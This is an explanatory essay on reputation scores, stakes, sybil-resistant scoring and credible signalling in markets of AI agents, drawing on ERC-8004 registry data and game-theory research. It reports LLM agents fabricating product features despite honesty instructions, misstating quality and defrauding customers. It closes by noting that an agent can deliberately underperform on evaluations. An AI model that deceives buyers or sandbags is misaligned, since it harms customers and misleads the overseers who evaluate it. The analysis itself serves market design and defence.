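At β = 0.90, the best choice depends on how good the agent's reputation is. With a volume of 0.3, honesty is worth 0.180 and cheating 0.165, because the reset cost takes up much of what the agent could steal. Cheating is better once the volume passes about 0.45, so buyers who see years of honest service may be dealing with an agent that hasn't yet had enough to steal. At β = 0.95, honesty is better at every volume, by a margin that grows as the agent's reputation improves.

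0.914 is only the point where reputation's effect on the temptation to cheat changes direction. When β is between about 0.909 and 0.914, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting, but the reset cost still keeps even a top-rated agent honest. Gatta and colleagues link β to how often customers arrive, because the next fee comes sooner when they arrive more often. This suggests that reputation works better for frequent small jobs than for rare large ones.

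Cheating is even more profitable if the agent can keep its old name. Suppose the market treats a fraud as one more bad rating, and each round moves the score 1% of the way towards the latest rating. A fraud then lowers a score of 0.95 to about 0.94, so the agent keeps nearly all of its reputation. Gatta and colleagues solved the full model numerically and found that cheating was generally profitable at a wider range of reputations in this case than when the agent had to start again. A platform should therefore flag proven fraud separately instead of averaging it into the score.

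Yang and colleagues also single out trusted sellers, but for a different reason. They assume buyers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully, so the same amount of lying produces fewer complaints. To compensate, their rule cuts a top-rated seller's score up to 4.6 times as much for the same excess of complaints. The multiplier follows from their assumption about buyers, which they didn't measure.

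Buyers in the Gatta model entrust more money to an agent as its reputation improves, however tempting it becomes for the agent to cheat. Real buyers can limit what the agent could steal. If the firm paid $5 per sensor in advance and $5 after testing, a supplier that shipped $4 rejects would make $1 per sensor, no more than it earns honestly. The supplier then has to trust the firm to pay the second half, unless a third party holds the money. Under ERC-8183, a draft blockchain standard, the client deposits the payment and an evaluator decides whether to release or refund it.

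### Stakes

A stake makes cheating less profitable even for an agent willing to abandon its name. In the Gatta model, the agent deposits a share *s* of the volume and forfeits it if it cheats, so cheating yields θ − *s* per dollar. But the stake also reduces the return on honest service to *f* − *as*, where *a* is what each deposited dollar could have earned elsewhere per round.

A fairly small stake can make honesty the better choice. At β = 0.90 and *a* = 0.03, a stake of 10% reduces the value of honesty at full volume from 0.600 to 0.570 and the value of cheating from 0.655 to 0.555, even though the stake covers only a seventh of what the agent could steal. This assumes that the agent always forfeits the stake after cheating. If only half of the frauds could be proved, cheating would be worth about 0.605 on average, which is more than honesty.

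Stakes work less well when locking up money is expensive. A cheat loses the stake once, but an honest agent pays to keep it locked up in every round, at a total cost of *as*/(1 − β). If *a* is greater than 1 − β, keeping the stake costs the honest agent more than forfeiting it costs the cheat. Gatta and colleagues examine a case with θ = 0.99, *f* = 0.1, β = 0.95 and *a* = 0.075. In the limit where scores don't move, a 20% stake in this case reduces honesty's lead at full volume from about 1.04 to 0.94, which makes cheating relatively more attractive but still much worse than honesty.

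They prove that, in this limit, a larger stake never turns an honest agent into a cheat as long as *a* is less than *f*. The guarantee no longer holds if the stake costs more than the agent earns in fees. A marketplace can lower that cost by paying interest on stakes or by accepting assets that have few other uses.

Stakes can also reduce the quality of honest work. Gatta and colleagues find that, among agents that never cheat, a larger stake leads to the same effort or less, because extra business is worth less to the agent. Effort tends to rise with maturity and to fall as ratings approach the maximum, when there is less to gain from improving them. They recommend setting the stake just high enough to prevent cheating.

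Numerical solutions of the full model mostly support the simple formulas. Larger stakes and higher discount factors generally shrink the range of reputations at which cheating is profitable. When scores move by 0.1% a round, the boundary between honesty and cheating almost matches the formula. The fit is worse at 1%, 10% and 20%, and temptation no longer rises steadily with reputation. The formulas therefore suit markets where reputations build up over thousands of deals better than markets where a few recent ratings largely determine a reputation.

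### Do language-model agents care about their reputation?

The idea of discounting future profits fits an agent's owner, who receives them, more naturally than it fits the agent. But an owner who delegates hundreds of deals a day doesn't decide each one, so the agent's habits matter too.

Those habits vary widely between models. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) compares groups of agents that could contribute tokens to a common pot, without a manager or any communication. Under the same rules, agents running on Claude always cooperated and agents running on Qwen never did.

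*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking results in favour of reputation. In its experiment, 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini used a system called RepuNet to rate each other, gossip and choose partners. Cooperation reached 93% in a prisoner's dilemma, 85% in a voluntary energy-saving scheme and 98% in an investment game, compared with 9%, 19% and 17% without RepuNet. Removing only the gossip made little difference, while removing only the ratings reduced cooperation to 46%, 29% and 26%. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving scheme was positive, so it probably gave agents few warnings about bad partners.

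RepuNet also prompted the agents to reflect on their own reputation and let them drop partners they disliked. Either could have raised cooperation, so the experiment doesn't show that the agents cooperated to avoid a bad rating. No agent could discard its name, so the experiment also left out the main weakness of reputation in an open system.

Zhu and colleagues tested the theory more directly, with eight models playing their helping game. When the game had no fixed end, the four models they class as reasoning models never helped if the agents couldn't gossip, but helped between 69% and 100% of the time if they could. When the game had a known end, these models mostly refused to help even with gossip. Cooperation also generally rose with the discount factor, especially in the reasoning models, which took it into account in their written reflections. These models can evidently follow the argument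 for protecting a reputation when a prompt sets out the game and the discount factor. A purchasing agent in a real market would have to estimate for itself how much future business is at risk.

Reputation did much less in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested six models in four games and scored the results from 0, when everyone defects, to 1, when everyone cooperates. The average was 0.07 in one-off games and 0.59 when the same partners played repeatedly. When partners changed every round but each agent could see its partner's recent record, the average was only 0.32. Adding the records of the partner's earlier partners lowered it to 0.23, although in theory this extra information helps agents tell a partner that cheated from one that defected to punish a cheat.

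Two of their findings conflict with the theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better when another round was less likely, but discounting implies it should work worse. The agents also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. Friedman and Resnick's argument requires buyers to favour established names. If buyers behaved like these agents, a supplier would gain by discarding even a good record. The second finding may partly reflect a tendency to cooperate at first, since agents lacked a history only in the first round.

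How much an agent seems to value the future can depend on one sentence in its instructions. Jung and colleagues reminded some agents that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total score. With this reminder, the gap between Qwen3-8B's cooperation rates with generous and exploitative partners grew from 53 to 80 percentage points, while a Llama model showed no improvement. Telling agents that future partners would see their choices had a smaller effect. Compared with telling them their choices were anonymous, it raised cooperation by about 12 points in reasoning models and 4 in instruction-tuned ones.

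In the experiment closest to a real market, by Yang and colleagues, agents wrote product listings for competing merchants. When competition was strong, they fabricated 63% to 80% of the product features they added, even with instructions to be honest. Cutting their scores and sales barely changed this. Fabrication fell only when the merchant's software responded to each drop in score with a note telling the agent to reconsider whatever might have hurt its reputation and sales. The note didn't mention honesty. When agents remembered the lesson, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two open models and by 17 and 34 in the two closed ones. Without that memory, they went back to inventing features once their scores recovered. Explaining the penalty in advance left fabrication near 50%.

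The platform can impose the penalty, but the note runs on the merchant's side, so the owner has to choose to install it. An owner who is losing sales has a reason to, but one who plans to cheat and leave does not. Even if an agent ignores the penalty, a low score reduces the seller's sales, which can limit the harm to buyers as long as the seller can't come back under a new name.

Owners may also supply some of the foresight their agents lack. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which owners gradually switched to whichever models earned the most. In games with a repeated partner, the average score rose from 0.59 to 0.99, because models that cooperated with cooperators earned more. They couldn't run the same simulation for the reputation games, where partners change every round.

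## Whether reputation scores can be made hard to fake

A supplier that depends on its reputation has a reason to be honest, but also a reason to fake reviews. In an open registry, it can register a few hundred fake buyers, have each one praise its sensors, and show the purchasing agent an excellent score. Whether this works depends on how the system calculates scores from reports.

The reports can be represented as a graph in which each registered identity is a point and each report is an arrow from the reporter to the identity it concerns, with a number for how favourable it is. A *reputation function* takes the whole graph and gives each identity a score. An attacker can't alter other participants' arrows, but it can add any number of points and draw any arrows from them.

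### Averages, weighted votes and flows

The simplest reputation function averages all the ratings an identity has received, whoever gave them. A supplier with *n* ratings averaging *m*, on a scale that ends at 100, needs *n*(τ − *m*)/(100 − τ) fake ratings of 100 to raise its average to a target τ. With 20 honest ratings averaging 70, it needs 40 fakes to reach 90. The number of fakes needed grows in proportion to the number of honest ratings, but more honest ratings never make the attack impossible.

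Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, gave more weight to reporters who had good scores. They designed EigenTrust for file-sharing networks, where some members passed off fake files as real ones. Traupman, in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, treats it as an application of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. Each member divides one unit of trust among the members that gave it good files. A member's score is the sum of the trust it receives, with each contribution multiplied by the giver's score. Because every score depends on other scores, the system starts from a guess and recalculates until the scores stabilize. In every round, a fixed fraction of all trust returns to a few members that the designers trust in advance. New identities that no established member trusts therefore gain nothing by praising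 one another.

An attacker that has earned a little real trust can still multiply it by using a fake identity. Suppose the fixed fraction is 15% and honest members send the attacker one unit of trust per round. If the attacker passes its trust on to honest members and gets none back, its score is 1. If it instead passes all its trust to one fake identity, which passes everything back, the trust circulates between the two and the attacker's score rises to about 3.6.

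A third approach gives a supplier a separate score for each observer, based on how much trust reaches the supplier from that observer. *Max-flow* scores treat each arrow as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust. Suppose the firm trusts one business partner up to 6 and another up to 4, and these partners trust a supplier up to 3 and 5 respectively. At most 3 units can flow through the first partner and 4 through the second, so the supplier's score for this firm is 7.

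### Why a score that treats everyone alike can be faked

A reputation function is *symmetric* if scores depend only on the pattern of arrows, not on the identities' names. Averages and basic PageRank are symmetric. A function is *rank-sybilproof* if nobody can use extra identities to catch up with an identity that used to rank above them. Cheng and Friedman proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005) that no symmetric function is rank-sybilproof, apart from useless ones such as one that gives everybody the same score.

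A small graph shows why. Suppose three buyers praise supplier A, one of them also praises supplier C, and a symmetric function ranks A above C. C's owner then registers a copy of each of the five identities and copies every report between them. The graph now consists of two identical halves, so any symmetric function must give A's copy the same score as A. C's owner now controls a supplier that ties with A. According to Loiseau's *Network Economics* (2016), the theorem holds even if the attacker can add only one identity.

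EigenTrust with its pre-trusted members isn't symmetric, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but the trust loop above shows that its scores can still be inflated. Max-flow isn't symmetric either, because the firm knows which half of the graph it is in. No path leads from the firm to the copied half, so every supplier there scores zero. To score above zero, the attacker needs honest participants to trust at least one of its identities, and all the trust that reaches its identities must pass through the arrows from those participants. If these arrows carry 3 units in total, no fake identity can score above 3, however many the attacker creates.

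Loiseau calls this property *value-sybilproof*: an attacker's extra identities can't score higher than the attacker could have scored without them. Max-flow is value-sybilproof but not rank-sybilproof, because if part of another agent's score comes through the attacker, the attacker can push that agent down the ranking by withdrawing its trust in it. PathRank scores each identity by its shortest chain of trust from the observer and resists both kinds of manipulation. Anyone whose shortest chain runs through the attacker is already further from the observer than the attacker is, so cutting that chain can't improve the attacker's rank.

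These functions give up much of what makes a public score useful, because a supplier can't advertise one number to all buyers and a new firm with no trusted partners sees a score of zero for everyone. Max-flow also takes a lot of computing in a large network. The limit on fake scores depends on how carefully honest buyers give out arrows. If they automatically trust any supplier that delivers a ten-cent order, an attacker can collect arrows cheaply.

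### Many identities with a modest score each

Max-flow limits the score of each fake identity but not their total. Suppose a supplier earns a score of 10 through honest work, then creates 100 identities and reports that each has done at least as much work for it. Max-flow calculates each score separately, so it counts the same links from the supplier's honest work toward every fake identity, and each also gets a score of 10.

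Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, therefore used a stricter test. They studied networks whose members do work for one another without payment, and where a good score entitles a member to receive work. The *profit* of an attack is the total score of all the attacker's identities in the eyes of honest members. Its *cost* is the score the attacker would have if all its identities were merged into one, so that only work for honest members counted. An attack is *strongly beneficial* if profit divided by cost grows without limit as the attacker adds identities. (An earlier impossibility proof had treated the cost as zero, because it ignored the work that first connects an attacker to the network.)

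Two proofs give conditions under which a reputation function is vulnerable to fake identities. In a parallel attack, the attacker vouches for many fakes side by side. This is strongly beneficial to the attacker if the function ignores unconnected identities, treats identities in the same position alike, and doesn't lower one fake's score when another appears next to it. In a serial attack, each fake vouches for the next in a chain, which works if scores don't fall along the chain. The max-flow reputation function is vulnerable to both attacks.

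Their positive result gives five conditions that together rule out strongly beneficial attacks:

- An identity has a positive score only if a chain of work connects it to the observer.
- Fake identities side by side share no more than one of them would have received alone.
- The scores along a chain of fakes add up to a finite total.
- Several routes to one identity count for no more than the same routes to separate identities.
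- Trust that passes along a chain is limited by its weakest link.

Under these conditions, the 100 fakes in the example would share at most 10 points instead of collecting 1,000. The theorem keeps the ratio of profit to cost finite, but it can still be large, and an attack that triples the return on honest work may still be worthwhile. A finite ratio of scores also doesn't always limit the work an attacker receives. For example, scores can't exceed 1 in a version of PageRank computed from one observer's position, but an attacker can still obtain unlimited work.

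Honest participants can also get lower scores. If a distributor introduces 100 honest small suppliers, the graph looks the same as it would in a parallel attack, so those suppliers must also share one supplier's score. Stannat and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how well such a function would encourage cooperation.

*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) applied the same idea to votes. In its system, all votes must reach a trusted collector through the network of trust at the same time. An attacker can get no more bogus votes counted than it has links to honest users.

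### A public registry in practice

The ERC-8004 standard for agents' identities and ratings went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and on two other blockchains a few days later. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and feedback entry on all three up to May 13.

The standard consists of three registries. The *identity registry* gives each agent a token, which its owner can sell, and a link to a file that lists its services. The *reputation registry* accepts feedback from any blockchain account except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators. Each entry contains a number, two free-text labels for what the number measures, and an optional link to evidence. The *validation registry* is for independent checks of an agent's work, but nobody had put it into operation on these blockchains by the end of the study.

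The reputation registry stores no official score. Whoever consults it chooses which reviewers and labels to include and gets back a plain average. The designers warn that an average over all reviewers is easy to manipulate, and they expect outside services to rate reviewers' credibility. Xiong and colleagues found that these ratings didn't exist yet.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
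| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Feedback entries | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of an entry | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
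| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that a score must meet before anyone can rely on it, and found that the registry met none of them.

*Commensurability* means that the numbers in an average measure the same thing on the same scale. Reviewers used the same number field for star ratings, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars, where the typical entry was about 1,660. Averaging only entries with the same label doesn't solve this. Among entries labeled "review" on Ethereum, the middle half ranged from 4 to 86 because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100.

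A score is *robust* if a few hostile entries can't move it arbitrarily. The most-rated agent had 1,552 entries with a mean of 99.9. The registry would accept a single entry of about −155,000, which would reduce that mean to zero. Limiting entries to between 0 and 100 would stop this attack but not ordinary inflation, since the median agent on each blockchain would need only one more rating of 100 to pass a threshold of 90.

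*Groundedness* means that each entry reflects a real transaction. Between 98.7% and 100% of entries cited neither a payment nor a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent anyone a payment of the type that x402 uses.

*Economic soundness* means that faking a score costs more than an attacker can earn from it. On Base, the median agent with traceable income had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of an entry. Past income only roughly indicates what an attacker could gain, and it omits payments that the researchers couldn't assign to one agent. But an entry costs about a quarter of a cent, so almost any gain would cover it.

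### How the flagging worked and how it could be wrong

A new blockchain account needs currency to pay transaction fees, so somebody has to fund it. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder, and so on, and flagged reviewers whose accounts led back to the same source. They linked accounts across the three blockchains and ignored funders that were smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain).

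The method can flag people who have nothing to do with each other. Currency exchanges often pay out withdrawals from ordinary accounts, so two strangers who bought their first coins at the same exchange could share a funder. A company might also run many accounts openly, for example to test whether agents respond. That would make its reviews dependent on one another, though not dishonest.

The rule can also miss coordinated reviewers. On Base, one operator funded 80 reviewer accounts through a smart contract, which the rule ignores. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 then never made another transaction. Xiong and colleagues found this group by other means. An attacker who knew the rule could also evade it by funding each account through a separate route.

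The behaviour of the largest groups suggests that much of the flagging is correct. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 entries, about three quarters of all feedback on that blockchain, and 73% of the entries gave a score of 70. But nobody can calculate an error rate without a list of accounts whose owners are known, so the flagged shares are better read as estimates of common funding than of fraud.

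The flagged reviews don't all inflate scores. Among Ethereum agents that had both flagged and other feedback, flagged entries raised the median agent's score by 11 points. The effect was larger among agents that offered a service, as one would expect if sellers were trying to attract customers. On BNB Smart Chain, flagged entries lowered the median score by 9 points. On Base they barely changed it. There, 98.5% of rated agents with no registration file had flagged feedback, which looks more like automated bulk rating than an effort to promote particular sellers. The study doesn't show that anybody lost money by relying on a score. But its findings about scales, averages, missing evidence and cost don't depend on the flagging, and they are enough to show that these scores are a poor guide to an unfamiliar agent.

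### Taking a score elsewhere

A supplier with a good record in one marketplace would like to use it in another. According to Reid and colleagues, MIT's Project NANDA is building a registry that would share reputation signals such as accuracy, timeliness and incident counts across many operators. Those signals come from agents' reports about each other, so the agents could inflate or poison them, and no operator would be responsible for the result.

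In an early look at ERC-8004 data, Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with feedback on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and their scores on the two blockchains were practically unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Nearly all of them scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, while on Base they ranged from 40 to 100. The low correlation partly reflects inflated scores, because there is little variation to compare when almost every agent gets a top mark. The agents also declared the links between their own identities on the two blockchains, and nobody had verified those links.

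Even an honest score may measure the wrong skill. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) compares two agents bidding to audit software that controls $10 million. The first has done 500 bug-fixing jobs, with a 92% success rate according to automated tests. The second has done only 50 such jobs, but it has also done 30 security audits, with an 85% success rate according to expert reviewers. A single score would favour the first agent, even though the second has shown more evidence of the skill the client needs. The paper proposes a separate "reputation card" for each type of work, on which expert review counts for more than an automated check. The proposal is untested, and there is no agreed scale yet for rating how strong a check is.

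A marketplace that accepts a supplier's score from another marketplace also needs the underlying reports, including what the task was and how somebody checked it. A signature from the first marketplace would prove where the score came from but not that the supplier earned it. If marketplaces accepted each other's scores without these reports, an attacker would build its reputation wherever that was easiest and use it wherever it was most valuable. Suppliers would also leave their bad records behind unless the new marketplace could find all their other identities.

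#### Praise that drowns out criticism

ERC-8004 scores cluster towards the top of the scale, most clearly on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain. Some of this is manipulation, but incentives offered in good faith can produce the same pattern. Suppose a platform can't test sellers' sensors itself, so it pays buyers a bonus when their reviews agree. In an example from Loiseau's lecture, half of all sellers are good, and 85% of their buyers have a good experience, compared with 45% of a bad seller's buyers. After a buyer has a bad experience, the chance that the seller is good is only about 21%, but the chance that another buyer had a good experience is still about 54%. A buyer who wants the bonus will therefore write a good review.

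*Peer prediction* corrects for this by paying more for agreement on an unlikely answer. The platform uses each review to forecast the next buyer's experience, and pays the reviewer according to the forecast's accuracy. With a suitable payment formula, honest reviewing is an equilibrium, but so is everyone writing good reviews regardless of their experience. The platform also has to know the underlying probabilities, and the method fails if the reviewer owns the account that the platform compares the review against.

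Averaging also hides an occasional fraud, but weighting each review by the value of the sale would help. If a supplier was rated 100 on each of 200 ten-cent sales and 0 on one fraudulent $20,000 sale, its weighted score would be close to zero, compared with a simple average of 99.5.

#### Good standing that feeds on itself

Suppose two suppliers are equally reliable, and one happens to get a good review first. If every purchasing agent picks the highest score, that supplier gets all the orders and later reviews, while the other never builds a record. Its lead then reflects how buyers choose more than the quality of its sensors. The effect grows if a second marketplace imports the score, sends the supplier more orders because of it, and reports those orders back as further evidence. Reid and colleagues describe such loops as a way for errors to spread, since each agent's reaction to a signal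 becomes part of the signal the next agent reads. A marketplace could weaken the loop by giving some small orders to lesser-known suppliers and by scoring the outcomes of orders instead of their number.

### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry define a fixed scale for each label, replace the average with a median, and limit how much any one reviewer can contribute. (One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.) Fixed scales would solve a real problem with little effort. A median would keep a single extreme entry from distorting the score, because an attacker needs about as many entries as everyone else combined to control it. But the average rated agent on Base has only about four entries, so five fake ones would be enough, and they cost less than two cents in total.

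*Proof of payment* would require each reviewer to show that they had bought something. ERC-8004 has an optional field for this, but nobody checks what reviewers put in it. On Base, 92.6% of entries that claimed a payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among entries with no evidence. The registry would have to confirm that the payment existed, came before the review and went to the agent. Confirming the recipient is harder because nearly all the payments cited on Base went into one shared escrow account rather than directly to the agent's wallet.

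Even a verified payment doesn't prove a real sale, since a supplier can buy from itself, as the circular payments in x402 traffic show. The supplier gets its money back, so a fake sale costs only the fees. If a marketplace charged 5%, faking a $20,000 sales history would cost $1,000, while shipping rejects on one $20,000 order would make the supplier $12,000. Payment records are therefore more useful when the marketplace also knows who owns the buyer and the seller.

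*Weighting by stake* gives reviewers influence in proportion to the money they lock up. This removes the benefit of splitting, because $1,000 counts the same under one name as under a hundred, but it lets a rich attacker buy influence. Reviewers could also forfeit their stake for a false review, if somebody can establish that it was false. Penalties bring back the problem of multiple identities. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks*, by Chitra, Penna and Schneider, studies systems in which operators pledge the same stake to secure several services. It proves that no penalty rule in those systems can deter both an attacker that keeps some of its identities out of the attack and one that attacks with several at once. The theorem doesn't carry over directly to reviews, but the designer of a review system would face the same two strategies.

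*Independent validation* checks the work itself instead of asking the customer. A validator could repeat a computation, verify a cryptographic proof that the agent ran it correctly, or use secure hardware to confirm what ran. These methods suit digital work that a machine can check. For the sensors, somebody has to physically test them, and the buyer has to trust the tester. Chishti and colleagues warn that agents and validators may collude to approve bad work, and they suggest assigning validators at random and tracking each one's reliability. Random assignment helps only if the attacker doesn't control most of the validators, so the registry's operator still needs to know who owns the validators.

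## What agents with opposed interests can credibly tell each other

A purchasing agent that can't trust a supplier's score can still question the supplier. But the supplier profits if the agent believes its answers, so the agent has to ask whether a dishonest supplier would have said the same thing. Four kinds of message differ in what stops a dishonest supplier from sending them:

| Kind of message | What the supplier might send | What limits a dishonest supplier |
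|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | "Our sensors are accurate to a tenth of a degree" | Only whatever interests it shares with the buyer |
| Costly signal | An offer to forfeit a deposit if the sensors fail a test | The offer costs a cheat more than an honest supplier |
| Checkable disclosure | A laboratory's signed test results | It can withhold results but can't forge them |
| Embedded instruction | Text meant to make the buyer's model do something | Only the buyer's own defences |

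### How much cheap talk can convey

*Cheap talk* takes no money or effort to send, and the receiver can't check it. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a receiver can believe when the two sides' interests partly agree.

Suppose the supplier's sensor suits a share ω of the firm's refrigerators. Only the supplier's agent knows ω, and to the firm every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The firm wants to order sensors for exactly that share. The supplier wants it to order for a share ω + *b*, where *b* is the supplier's bias, because it wants to sell a bit more, but not so much that returns cancel the profit. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual order and the order it wanted.

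Exact reports can't be credible here. If the firm believed the supplier's report, a supplier with ω = 0.5 and *b* = 0.1 would report 0.6. If the firm learned to subtract 0.1, the supplier would report 0.7.

Vague reports can be credible. With *b* = 0.1, suppose the supplier says "low" if ω is under 0.3 and "high" otherwise. The firm orders the average of the range it hears, 0.15 or 0.65. A supplier at exactly 0.3 wants an order of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so it has no preference between the two reports. Below 0.3 the supplier prefers the smaller order and above 0.3 the larger one, so it never gains by lying.

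A third message is impossible at this bias. Each range has to be longer than the one below it by 4*b*, or the supplier at the boundary would prefer the higher message. Three ranges would have lengths ℓ, ℓ + 0.4 and ℓ + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 even if ℓ is zero. With two ranges, the lower one has length (1 − 4*b*)/2, which is zero at *b* = 0.25. At that bias or above, the firm learns nothing and orders 0.5 whatever it hears. At a bias of 0.01, seven messages are possible. At any bias, there is also an equilibrium in which the firm ignores every message, because a supplier that expects to be ignored has no reason to send informative ones.

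The vagueness hurts both sides. At *b* = 0.1, two messages reduce the firm's average loss from 0.083 to 0.031, but knowing ω exactly would reduce it to zero. The supplier loses 0.041 on average and would lose only 0.01 if it could prove ω. So even a biased supplier can gain from making its claims checkable.

Often the two sides don't have even this much in common. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves for one game that cheap talk conveys nothing when every type of sender wants the same response. Good and bad suppliers both want the firm to pay in advance, so the firm learns nothing from hearing "our sensors are good." The paper also shows that messages convey some information if the cost of sending them differs even slightly between types.

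Language models don't behave as this theory predicts. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the sender's role, told them the state, the bias and the payoffs, and collected 39,569 messages. Without hints about the equilibrium, the models typically reported the state plus their bias rather than something vague. A receiver that knows the bias can subtract it to recover the state. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports came within 0.002 of the sum of state and bias. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. When the researchers told the models how many ranges the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of messages, and the other four almost never did.

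This is weak evidence of honesty. Hasani Balyani and colleagues scored messages with a statistical receiver that had already learned to decode them, and with such a receiver truthful messages score higher than vague ones. They say the result doesn't show what the models would do where vague messages score higher. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which people also revealed more than the theory predicts and listeners sometimes gave biased messages too much weight.

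### Signals that cost a cheat more

In Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling, an expensive message is believable when it is worth sending for an honest party but not for a dishonest one. On the firm's order of 2,000 sensors, an honest supplier earns $2,000 and one that ships rejects earns $12,000. A signal therefore has to cost the honest supplier less than $2,000 and the dishonest one more than $12,000.

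A flat fee can't separate an honest supplier from a cheat, because the cheat would pay any fee the honest supplier would. A warranty can do so if the supplier deposits *D* dollars and forfeits them when the sensors fail an independent test. If the test fails rejects with probability *q* and good sensors with probability *p*, the cheat expects to lose *qD* and the honest supplier *pD*. Leaving aside the cost of tying up the money, the deposit separates them if *qD* is at least the cheat's $12,000 gain and *pD* is at most the honest supplier's $2,000 gain. Such a deposit exists only if the test is at least six times as likely to fail rejects as good sensors. With *q* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.05, a $24,000 deposit removes the cheat's whole gain and leaves the honest supplier $800. Unlike a stake that a marketplace demands from everyone, this deposit is voluntary, so a buyer can learn something from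 a supplier's decision to offer it.

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated such an offer in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*. Sellers running on GPT-4o privately chose the true quality of their goods and the quality they advertised. When only ratings restrained them, they misstated quality. When they could also attach a deposit that a buyer would win by successfully challenging a false claim, they deceived buyers less and the market as a whole did better, even when the researchers sent sellers messages about financial distress. But a challenge in this simulation always reveals the truth (*q* = 1 and *p* = 0), which real tests of sensors or software don't always do.

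Many older signals worked because they took effort. A tailored cover letter, for example, once suggested that the applicant was able and interested enough to write it. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) applies Spence's signalling theory to this kind of writing and models what happens to a labour market when language models make it effortless. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies what happened when the platform Freelancer.com gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Letters became better tailored to the job, and the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. The fall was immediate and larger among experienced employers, who turned to applicants' work histories instead.

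Supplier agents can produce proposals, portfolios and sample reports with almost no effort, so a purchasing agent can probably learn very little from them. Work histories are harder to fake only if somebody keeps invented customers out of the record. A sample that the supplier picks shows the best work it has, or the best it could copy. A task that the purchasing agent picks, with a short deadline, is more informative because a supplier without the skill can't complete it with reasonable effort or expense.

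Prices can also signal whether a seller has a reason to mislead buyers, if the buyers know how to interpret them. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated markets in which four experts served four customers, all running on GPT-5.1. Each customer had a big or a small problem, and only the expert could tell which. One treatment cost the expert 2 and solved only small problems, while the other cost 6 and solved both. If customers can see which treatment they get, an expert that charges 3 and 7 earns 1 either way and has no reason to prescribe the wrong one. Customers should therefore look for equal profit margins.

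The GPT-5.1 customers looked for low prices instead. One-off markets mostly broke down unless experts were liable for solving the problem or were instructed to care about overall efficiency. In markets that ran for 16 rounds, most customers took part, but experts without instructions to care about others kept defrauding them. Letting customers see the treatment worked no better than having no rule, although in theory it should have doubled the market's total income. A marketplace that relies on buyers' agents to infer honesty from incentives may need to do some of that reasoning for them, for example by flagging sellers who earn more by giving bad advice.

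### Evidence that can be withheld but not forged

A signed laboratory report is a *checkable disclosure*. Suppose quality runs evenly from 0 to 100, buyers pay in proportion to the quality they expect, and every supplier has a report that costs nothing to show. If no supplier showed its report, buyers would assume a quality of 50. Suppliers above 50 would then show their reports, so buyers would assume 25 for the rest. Suppliers above 25 would then show theirs, and so on, until only the worst supplier had nothing to gain from showing its report. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this *unravelling* argument in 1981. Unravelling is attractive for open systems because nobody has to force suppliers to disclose.

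It fails if disclosure is expensive. If showing a report costs as much as 10 points of quality, suppliers below 20 keep quiet.

Silence is also ambiguous when some suppliers have no report to show. If only half of them have one, those with results below about 41 can withhold theirs and pass for suppliers that never tested. A supplier might also run ten tests and show only the best one, so the buyer needs to know how many there were. The buyer also has to treat silence as bad news, but agents that overlook what a price list implies may well do the same with a missing report.

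Unravelling can also expose information that a buyer would rather keep private. If buyers could prove their spending limits, those with low limits would do so to get a discount, and sellers would conclude that those who stayed silent had high limits. Reid and colleagues describe credentials with *selective disclosure*, which can prove that a buyer has sufficient funds without showing the balance. The supplier learns that the firm can pay $20,000, but not how much more it could pay.

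Ability is similarly one-sided. An agent that can solve a hard problem can fail on purpose, but an agent that can't solve it can't pretend otherwise. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds a theory on this asymmetry. In the theory, one agent ranks above another if it can pass every evaluation the other can. An agent can then pose as any agent ranked below it, but not as one ranked above it.

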